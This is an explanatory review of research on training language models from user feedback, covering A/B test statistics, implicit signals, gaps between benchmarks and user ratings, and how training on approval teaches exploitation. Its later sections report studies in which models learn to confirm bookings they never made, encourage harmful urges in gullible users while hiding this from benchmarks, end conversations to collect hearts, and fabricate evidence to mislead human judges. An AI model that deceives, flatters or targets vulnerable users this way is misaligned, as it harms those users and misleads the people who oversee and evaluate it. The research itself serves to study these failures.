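Detecting a relative change of 2.28%, the size of Composer's gain in persisting edits, takes about 30 million prompts per arm if users react to 0.1% of prompts. If they react to 30%, which is about how often Tencent's users accept suggestions, 70,000 per arm are enough. This is a strong reason to prefer common implicit signals to rare explicit ones, even when the rare ones are easier to interpret.

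These numbers assume that prompts are independent, which they usually aren't. Companies assign each person to one version, so someone who is generous with hearts may give dozens to the same version. Han and colleagues ran a live test with at least a million prompts in each arm. They assigned users at random but calculated the margins of error as if every prompt were independent, so the true margins are probably wider. Rahman and colleagues found the same problem with lines of code from one project. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a remedy in which a figure is calculated for each user before users are compared. The Copilot team also counts at most 35,000 retained characters per person, so that a few very busy programmers can't decide the result.

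### Learning from what users write

Users write complaints far more often than they give hearts, and they often explain what went wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn after the opening prompt in 109 conversations and found that more than half of those turns contained feedback. Praise was rare, and some of it came from users congratulating a model for ignoring its safety rules. An AI classifier found only 36% of the turns that the researchers had marked as feedback. Training on responses that took the complaints into account helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that such feedback is a noisy training signal.

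Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They inserted errors into good answers and asked models to improve them, with or without a complaint that explained the error. The larger of their two models fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it, while the smaller one fixed 77.9% and 42.7% respectively. Yet an AI judge comparing the larger model's two revisions more often chose the one written without the complaint, which would lead a developer relying on the judge to conclude that the complaints were useless. This happened partly because the judge favoured stylistic changes over substantive corrections.

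On real conversations, complaints raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89%. This result is weaker because the automatic check for whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human annotators. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had models revise single answers and did not train any, so their results are good evidence that complaints contain useful information, but not that training on them works.

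Many complaints also concern only the person who makes them. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model should not start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to classify real complaints, and it labeled 47.9% as applying to all users with the same question. A human annotator agreed with most of its labels.

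Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on follow-up messages without converting them into ratings at all. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, receives a full sentence, and objects. The method shows the model this objection and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer. The reward for a token is

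log(probability with the follow-up) − log(probability without it)

The superfluous words become less likely once the model has seen the objection, so they get a negative reward, and training makes them rarer. After training on 14,000 real conversations, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters improved on every benchmark the researchers tried. A smaller one improved on some but got worse at difficult mathematics and coding prompts. Because these gains were measured on benchmarks, several of which use AI judges, it is unclear whether users would notice them. The conversations were also old logs from other companies' models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which likewise used stored conversations, predicts major gains from letting a deployed model keep learning from its own users, as Composer does.

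### Whose reactions are missing

At a rate of 0.1%, 999 messages in every 1,000 get no heart, and Meta's classifier treats them all as examples of what users don't love. RLinf's system likewise records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user has only stopped to think. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate liking a response from reacting to it:

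observed reaction = satisfied (0 or 1) × inclined to react (0 or 1)

Suppose that an assistant's factual answers and its casual chat both satisfy 80% of users. Half of the satisfied users copy a factual answer, but only 5% copy a chat reply, and dissatisfied users never copy. The copying rates are then 40% and 4%, so a reward based on copying would make the factual answers look ten times as good. Most users who don't copy are also satisfied, about 67% of them for factual answers and 79% for chat.

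Wang and colleagues train one estimator for users' satisfaction and another for their tendency to react. They prove that the resulting reward model is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but this condition is hard to meet. For example, a copying rate of 4% could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and few of them copy, or that 5% are satisfied and most of them copy, and data on copying alone can't distinguish these cases. They tested their method by hiding known ratings according to rules they had chosen, which is easier than recovering the opinions of people who never gave any.

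Some users leave without reacting to the response. Kleine Buening and colleagues drew their data from roughly 20,000 conversations, but had to drop about 6,000 that ended after a single response. Presumably some of those users had got what they wanted and others had given up. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much such gaps could distort an average score. Their recorded sessions have an average success score of 73.2, but the true average would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions were abandoned, went unrecorded and deserved a zero.

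A score can improve because dissatisfied users leave. If 100 of 1,000 users complain one month, half of them quit, and only the other half complain the next month, the complaint rate falls from 10% to about 5% (50 of 950) with no change in the model. An A/B test can detect this if the company keeps counting everyone it originally assigned. The Copilot team, for instance, measures the proportion of users who accept suggestions on at least two different days.

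Some harms appear only after the user has reacted. Copilot last checks an accepted suggestion after five minutes, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner over the committed code and found that vibe-coding sessions had introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as people writing their own code. Users had also kept a larger share of the agent's work in those sessions than in sessions where they wrote some of the code themselves, so rewarding kept code would have favoured the riskier work. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that Tencent's method has a related weakness, because the code a user finally leaves in place may be a quick workaround that the model then learns.

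## Whether benchmark gains show up in users' ratings

Developers who pick the model with the better benchmark score usually assume that users will prefer it. Testing this requires a product that can run on different models, ratings from its users, and benchmark scores for the same models on similar work. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) had all three in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, which used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that runs on models from several companies.

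### Two changes of model

About 15,000 people used the agent in over 36,000 sessions. Each time it finished a piece of work, the chat window showed a prompt to rate it from one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, which left 1,747 rated sessions with an average of 4.07 stars. Rated sessions had more user messages than unrated ones, so the ratings come disproportionately from more involved users. The two groups were otherwise similar.

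Chen and colleagues ran A/B tests of several versions of the agent. Switching from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet raised ratings by about 5%, and switching from Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-5 lowered them by about 7%. Both margins of error exclude zero, though the first does so only after the researchers used another model to predict the missing ratings. By comparison, showing users the agent's plan raised ratings by about 3%.

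The researchers then sorted sessions by type of task. For seven types, they compared the change in ratings with the change on a matching benchmark. The table shows four of the seven.

| Kind of task | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4: ratings | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4: benchmark | Claude 4 to GPT-5: ratings | Claude 4 to GPT-5: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing vaguely described issues | +14.1% | +9.7% | −6.1% | +15.8% |
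| Research | +11.6% | 0.0% | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1% | +2.3% | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6% | −5.5% | −17.9% | +19.0% |

For vaguely described issues, the switch to Claude 4 Sonnet improved both the benchmark score and users' ratings. GPT-5 scored 15.8% higher than Claude 4 Sonnet on the benchmark, but users rated it 6.1% lower. The gap was wider for writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19.0% higher and users rated it 17.9% lower. GPT-5 beat Claude 4 Sonnet on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude 4 Sonnet for four of the seven kinds of task.

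Chen and colleagues summarise each switch with a correlation, which is 1 if ratings and benchmark scores change in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. They report 0.66 for the switch to Claude 4 Sonnet. For the switch to GPT-5, they report −0.18 in their table and −0.11 in their text.

Seven points are too few to conclude much from either correlation. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.66 about one time in ten, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.94. For the switch to GPT-5, the plausible range is −0.82 to 0.66. Recalculating the GPT-5 correlation from the seven printed rows gives about +0.30 instead of −0.18, and leaving out just the row for continuous integration (automatic checks that run whenever someone changes the code) turns it negative, to about −0.35. Each point is also uncertain. The percentages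 printed for users' behaviour are consistent with samples of 231 sessions with Claude 4 Sonnet and 133 with GPT-5, so most kinds of task probably had a few dozen rated GPT-5 sessions at most.

The correlation also measures only whether ratings changed most where benchmark scores did, which is narrower than the developer's question. It could be a perfect 1 even if users rated the new model lower than the old one for every kind of task, provided ratings fell least where benchmark gains were largest. The average rating, which is better evidence of a mismatch, fell by 7% (margin of error 2% to 12%) when GPT-5 replaced a model that it beat on nearly every benchmark.

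This result comes from one agent and three models from 2025, but it isn't the only such case. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes Copilot Arena, an earlier project in which programmers chose between pairs of code completions in their own editors. Their choices produced a different ranking from offline tests, perhaps partly because delays affected whether they accepted a suggestion.

### Benchmark questions in users' own accounts

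Some of the mismatch may arise because users don't use quite the same system that benchmarks test. A benchmark normally sends each question to a model with no record of earlier conversations, but chatbot products often add text to the question. For example, ChatGPT keeps memories about the user, and Gemini can draw on the user's search history. The model reads this text along with the question, so the same question can get different answers in two people's accounts.

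*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compares models' answers in users' accounts with their answers outside them. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users. Each participant pasted 13 prompts, nine of which asked for recommendations, into their own account and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user's history. When the prompt asked for companies, 93% of the answers without a history included Tesla, compared with 35% of the answers from users' accounts.

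More varied recommendations may well be an improvement, since people have different tastes, but a medical question has one right answer, so variation means some users get a wrong one. On one of the two medical questions, users' accounts produced all four possible answers, including some that the models never gave without a history. Only four of the 13 prompts came from benchmarks, and the researchers chose questions whose answers already varied without personalisation, so the results don't show how often personalisation changes an answer. Nor do they separate its effect from any other differences between the app and the bare model, such as the company's standing instructions to its chatbot.

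Wang and colleagues estimated the effect on a larger set of questions by simulating ten users. They gave the models either past conversations from a public collection or a short description of the person asking, then asked 514 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated runs without a user, and Gemini consistently scored lower with a simulated user than in any run without one. The variation was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard, where the top two models were 0.6 points apart.

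According to Wang and colleagues, variation of this size could completely reorder the ranking. That would happen only if personalisation affected some models more than others, because a loss of two points for every model would leave the order unchanged. The study covered only two small models, both since superseded, so it can't settle whether the effect differs between models. It does show that benchmarks test a version of the chatbot that many of its users never see.

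### Ratings of whole products

People who rate a chatbot are also rating its interface, its speed and its rules about what it will discuss. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) report a survey of users of seven chat assistants, conducted in late 2025. They received 388 responses and used 237 of them to compare the assistants. Average satisfaction, on a scale of one to five, was 3.80 for Claude, 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, 3.51 for Gemini and 2.95 for Llama, which came last.

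Awan and colleagues write that users rate the top three assistants about equally despite vast differences in benchmark performance. But the survey is too small to rule out a moderate difference in satisfaction. Only 45 people rated Claude and 139 rated ChatGPT, so the true gap between the two could be about a third of a point in either direction. Each assistant's ratings also come from people who chose to use it, and those who disliked it may have stopped using it.

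The highest-rated reason for choosing ChatGPT was its interface, and for DeepSeek a recommendation from someone else. Claude users gave the highest ratings to its suitability for their work and the quality of its answers, the two reasons closest to what a benchmark measures. Claude also had the highest rating of any assistant for technical tasks, 4.00, compared with 3.65 for ChatGPT. Asking about a particular kind of work may reveal differences that don't appear in an overall rating.

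The largest difference in the survey was between two groups of ChatGPT users. Those who had started with ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16, while those who had tried another assistant first gave it 2.82. This gap of 1.34 points is wider than the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated assistants. Awan and colleagues suggest that people become attached to the first tool they use, but people who tried another assistant first may also be harder to please. In either case, a company could raise its average rating by attracting more first-time users, without improving the model.

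The respondents came mostly from technology forums and professional networks, and about 80% used an AI assistant daily. Most chatbot users are less expert, and their ratings may depend on different things.

### Whether maintainers would merge the code

A project's maintainers are more demanding users because they have to maintain the code they accept. METR's experiment with maintainers and SWE-bench Verified also gives some evidence on whether benchmark gains carry over to their judgments. Maintainers approved more work from newer models, but their approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. This difference is only weakly significant, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when only models that led the field at release are compared.

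Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. A benchmark can therefore overstate one model's progress and understate another's.

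METR's maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old issues, whereas *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined real decisions on 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) that agents had submitted on GitHub. Maintainers merged 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 59% from Claude Code and 43% from GitHub Copilot. People use these agents for different work in different projects, so the percentages aren't a ranking of quality. Across all the agents, maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements.

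A pull request can be rejected for reasons other than its quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 attempted fixes and identified 12 causes of failure. Some fixes were incomplete or failed their tests, but others weren't merged because of timing or the project's workflow.

A merge also doesn't prove that the work was good. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. For example, if 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others when maintainers merged them, so more careful review might not have caught the problems.

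Performance improvements are especially hard to judge by reading the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that were supposed to make software faster. Eighteen did, while nine made no significant difference or made performance worse. Many of the changes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the original, slow code, so they could not have shown whether the change worked.

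### How FrontierCode grades for merging

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, developed FrontierCode to build maintainers' standards into a static benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer also listed criteria and decided which ones a change must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any of these "blockers" scores zero. One that meets them all receives a weighted score across all the criteria, including less essential ones such as readability.

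Several kinds of check apply the criteria:

- Ordinary tests check whether the change works. If a correct solution uses different names from the ones a test expects, an AI model may adapt the test to fit.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which would have exposed the uninformative tests in *Merged, Not Measured*.
- A scope check limits which files the agent may change and how much it may add.
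- An AI model reviews qualities that are hard to test, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

In one task, the agent has to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each multi-line warning, then printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, so an ordinary test would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

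Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps this method but has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the request doesn't state but a competent programmer would infer. For example, if the request mentions a bug that also exists in a related place, the agent should fix it in both.

The new version separates models that had looked similar. Eight models scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1, and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on both. Cognition's SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third place to sixth. Weeks earlier, *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) had promoted the model with its score on version 1.1. Cognition has a conflict of interest in grading coding models because it sells them, but this result went against its interest. Version 2.0 changed both the size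 of the tasks and the grading, so the scores can't show whether SWE-2 fell behind because its code was less mergeable or because it struggled with larger tasks.

Cognition calls FrontierCode 2.0 its best attempt yet to evaluate user experience. Maintainers recorded their preferences in advance, though, so a model may meet all their criteria and still annoy a user who has to wait for it or correct it.

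### What a disagreement means

When users prefer the model with the lower benchmark score, the benchmark may not measure something they need. Alternatively, users may be rewarding something other than correct work, such as speed, a confident summary or agreement with their own views. Telling these explanations apart requires measurements other than ratings.

Researchers can also look at what users do with the work. In the OpenHands study, users pushed code (sent it to the project's shared copy) in 61% of sessions with Claude 4 Sonnet and 45% with GPT-5. This supports the idea that Claude's work was more useful as well as more pleasant to receive. Pushes and ratings correlated only weakly across sessions (0.117), so the two measures are far from interchangeable.

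Other data from the same sessions seem to favour GPT-5, but the difference may partly reflect how many messages users sent. An AI model that looked for signs of trouble in users' messages found that the agent had misunderstood the user in 28% of sessions with Claude and 18% with GPT-5, and had left work unfinished in 46% and 35%. People sent an average of 19 messages to Claude and 14 to GPT-5, and users who give up early leave fewer complaints for the model to find. Chen and colleagues interpret the shorter sessions as a sign that people had stopped engaging, although some users may have stopped because the job was done.

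Blind review by experts avoids this problem. METR's maintainers found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, though the comparison isn't exact because they reviewed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, not Claude 4 Sonnet. Together with the pushes, this finding makes it more likely that the benchmarks missed a real weakness in GPT-5's code than that users were merely charmed by Claude.

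Researchers can also hold correctness fixed. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a study of coding agents that do unnecessary defensive work, developers rate only runs that completed the task, so any difference in their ratings must come from something other than correctness. The rating scale is based on how easy the code is to maintain, how long the run took and how many corrections it needs. Developers also state whether they would accept the result as it is. If a model's advantage with users disappeared under these conditions, its users had probably been responding to correctness.

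Asking several narrow questions is another way to separate the explanations. According to *PersonaCodeBench*, Agent Arena, a platform that evaluates agents in live sessions, separately measures whether users confirm that the task is done, whether they praise or complain, and how much they have to correct the agent. If a model gets more praise but no more confirmed tasks and no fewer corrections, it is probably pleasing users in some way unrelated to the work.

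Finally, users can rate the same work before and after checking it. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) does this with AI models playing the users of an agent that carries out tasks on websites. When the agent had failed to take the required action, average satisfaction fell from 3.55 out of 5 on delivery to 2.39 after the simulated users looked at the site. The drop shows how much a good rating can depend on the user not having checked the work, though real users may be more or less trusting than simulated ones.

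The second rating isn't always the better one. Some simulated users had asked the agent only for a draft, or to wait for their review before going ahead. On delivery, they judged the task done in 62% of these cases because the agent had stopped where they wanted it to. After they checked the site and found it unchanged, average satisfaction fell to 1.86, even though the agent had followed their instructions.

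## How training on approval teaches a model to exploit users

When users approve of work without checking it, their ratings mislead anyone who relies on them. If a developer trains a model on those ratings, they also change how the model behaves. The reward in this training doesn't depend on why the user was pleased, so a correct answer, a confident wrong answer and a compliment all count the same if each gets a thumbs up. The model can therefore learn to deceive or flatter users without any intention to deceive. If it occasionally produces a deceptive or flattering response by chance and gets a better reaction than usual, training makes such responses more likely.

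An exploit can also develop gradually. Suppose a chatbot usually gives smokers four sentences about the health risks, but users slightly prefer the occasional response with three. After a round of training, three sentences are normal and some responses have only two. If users keep preferring shorter warnings, the warning eventually disappears, although no single round changed much.

### An experiment with simulated users

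In an early experiment, published in November 2024, Williams and colleagues tested how far this process goes when users reward bad behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every conversation. Other language models simulated the users.

In each round of training, the current model talked to a fresh set of simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignored the rest. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes responses like the first group more likely and responses like the second less likely. KTO suits this feedback because it needs only a good or bad label for each response. The next round started with the new model, and the researchers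 continued until the ratings stopped rising.

The researchers built four settings that illustrate different weaknesses in users' feedback. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on.

Users often can't see everything a system did. In the booking setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the chatbot calls a booking tool that returns an error the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so the model learned to confirm bookings it had never made. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. A real traveller would discover at the airport that the booking didn't exist, after their thumbs up had already been added to the training data.

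People also like agreement. In the political setting, the model learned to infer users' opinions from their questions and agree strongly, however extreme those opinions were. In the therapy setting, users described an urge to gamble, steal or commit violence, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medicines from her pharmacy to pay for more tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her it was borrowing, not stealing.

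Users usually react to a response before they see its consequences. In the advice setting, the user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying a cigarette. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience at first and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, but it isolates a real problem, because a rating given straight after a conversation can't reflect a harm that takes months to appear.

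### Why it pays to target a few users

Most people who tell a chatbot about an addiction probably don't want it to encourage the addiction, but a model may be able to identify the few who do from what they reveal about themselves. To test this, Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users in the therapy setting into gameable users, who approved of responses that harmed them, and ordinary users, who preferred good advice.

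A made-up example shows what a model gains by telling gameable users from ordinary ones. Suppose 2% of users are gameable. Honest replies please 80% of ordinary users and 40% of gameable ones, while flattery pleases 30% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones.

| What the model does | Approval from ordinary users | Approval from gameable users | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
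| Flatters everyone | 30% | 90% | 31.2% |
| Flatters only gameable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Flattering everyone gets far less approval than honesty because it displeases most users. Flattering only the gameable users gets more approval than honesty, but raises the average by just one percentage point. Among gameable users the difference is 50 points, which is large enough to affect training because training acts on reactions to individual responses. Targeted flattery gets more approval than honesty however few gameable users there are, while flattering everyone does so only if gameable users make up more than half of all users.

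The model in the table recognises gameable users perfectly, which a real model could not do. With these numbers, flattery gains 50 points of approval from a gameable user and loses 50 from an ordinary one, so it raises approval on average whenever a user is more likely than not to be gameable. If only 2% of users are gameable, the model can reach that threshold only by detecting a sign that is more than 49 times as common among them as among ordinary users. Suppose 60% of gameable users and 1% of ordinary users write in a certain style. Out of 10,000 users, 120 gameable and 98 ordinary ones do. Flattering all 218 gains 60 approvals and loses 49, a net gain of 11.

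In the experiment, a profile described each gameable user as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and each ordinary user as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It responded differently to two users who differed only in their character traits.

The sign that identifies gameable users doesn't have to be related to gullibility. In one variant, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to exploit the gameable users even faster than when their profiles called them gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. In another variant, both groups began with identical profiles and messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations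 with gameable users and 20% of those with ordinary users.

Half of the users in these variants were gameable, so even a weak sign that a user was gameable was enough to make flattery worthwhile. The researchers did not show that a model can find gameable users who are both rare and hard to recognise. Based on the arithmetic, that would probably be much harder.

### What the standard tests missed

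A developer might try to catch such a model with a static benchmark before release. Williams and colleagues tried two existing tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions after the user has suggested an answer. In the other, it comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics that the user claims to like or to have written. The toxicity test measures how often the model's completions of unfinished sentences are offensive.

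Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, scores did not change. Adding safety examples to the training data improved test scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place.

The tests missed the problem because they never created the conditions in which the models misbehaved. A quiz question or half a sentence contains no hidden error and no user who wants encouragement. The behaviour was not limited to the training conversations, since a model trained only in the advice setting also lied consistently about bookings. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that only a certain cue triggers, though here ordinary training on feedback, not an attacker, created it.

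When the researchers told a model to reason in writing before replying, it often planned to manipulate gameable users, and almost always claimed that this was for their own good. Sometimes it misread a user's profile to justify its advice. This reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its reply, and the researchers needed an extreme prompt to get more than vague justifications.

The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment shows what training does when users are gameable, but not how many real users are. The booking tool also failed every time. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour, but all the models were small by current standards. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long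 as a small minority of real people give feedback like this, which can only be tested with real users.

### Meta's live test

Meta has tried training on approval in its Meta AI chatbot. It trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The versions differed only in the weight on Love reactions, as predicted by the classifier Meta had trained on users' heart reactions. Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users to the three versions.

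| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with baseline | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so they predict annotators' opinions, not users'. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on Love reactions. Han and colleagues say the gain in Love reactions came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which understates a 16% fall.

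The 28% increase is too large to be chance. With its margin of error, the 9.7% increase could be anywhere from 0.7% to 18.7%. Even that range doesn't account for people who give many hearts, so the moderate version may not have gained anything.

People often put a heart on the last message of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the classifier's training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The classifier gave farewells high scores, and the models trained on those scores began to end conversations that users hadn't finished. One replied to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, and the aggressive version answered gibberish with a goodbye on every turn. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

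Farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. The share of responses containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points in the aggressive version. If those responses are twice as likely as average to get a heart, they add only about 2% to the total. Most of the rest probably comes from tone, since Han and colleagues found that responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Someone who uses a chatbot for company may well prefer a warmer one, so part of the increase could be a real improvement. It is much harder to tell how much of the cheerfulness is an exploit than it is with a goodbye in the middle of a conversation, which obviously is one.

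Han and colleagues discovered the problem by reading responses. Users' reactions did not reveal it, because the version with the most goodbyes also received the most hearts. A user who finds a goodbye odd may leave without reacting, which barely affects the score when few messages get a heart.

### Convincing people that wrong answers are right

People can give a response a heart without believing anything false. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training models on approval also makes people worse at judging correctness. The study used models that are now old and small, but it had real people judge answers whose correctness was known.

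Researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They rewarded it using a reward model based either on people's judgements of such arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses. They trained another model to write programs and rewarded it when a program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This reward imitated human approval, because a pilot study had shown that people checking programs mostly write a few simple tests of their own.

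The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. Readers had three minutes per answer, programmers had ten per program, and both earned more for correct judgements. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41% to 65% after training with the first reward model and from 47% to 70% after training with the Chatbot Arena reward. The share of wrong programs that programmers accepted rose from 30% to 48%, although this result is only just significant because there were so few programmers.

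The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence, including statistics, and at keeping its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied more on running tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a person wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training usually failed the first. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they were not being careless.

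When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of favouring answers that could pass a quick check, the models did improve, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

### How much agreement people want

Real people seem to reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute where members of an online forum had judged them to be wrong, then read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that was or wasn't sycophantic.

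In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more, and were more willing to use it again. In the live conversations, the sycophantic chatbot left people about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than the other chatbot did. Participants therefore preferred the version that may have served them worse.

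Each participant saw only one version, so they couldn't compare the flattery with franker advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people each talked briefly to three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

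Two later studies suggest that the preference has a limit. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, three with different instructions and one with none. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions with one version. They rated the version told to put accuracy before agreement 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. The accuracy-first version also got the lowest satisfaction ratings. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

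However, people did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the version without instructions. Naveed and Fain also didn't vary agreement separately from warmth, so people may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its disagreement.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that making a chatbot more sycophantic slightly lowered its ratings. They had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, in some cases after talking to a chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only weakly significant.

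These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the ordinary chatbots were already sycophantic. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial inclination than against it. People seem to prefer an agreeable chatbot to a challenging one but gain little from further flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, training on average approval wouldn't push models much further towards sycophancy, but it would penalise a developer who tried to reduce it.

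An average can also combine people who want more flattery with people who want less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' posts about ChatGPT, describes both kinds. Some people wrote that its praise became worthless once they realised it would validate anything, while others defended it as a form of therapy. A model that can tell these users apart has the same opportunity as the model in the invented example.

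People can also like flattery when they notice it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked people to rate chatbots for sycophancy, and the scores of the more and less sycophantic ones differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large gap. Users who recognise flattery this easily may still reward it if they want it.

### When users can check the result

Cursor's users are different because they are trying to make a program work. Flattery is less useful to them, and nobody likes a program that crashes. In the invented example, targeting gameable users increases a model's approval only because they approve of flattery more often than honesty. If visible failures lowered their approval rate for bad work from 90% to below 40%, their rate for honest work, a model would get the most approval by being honest with everyone.

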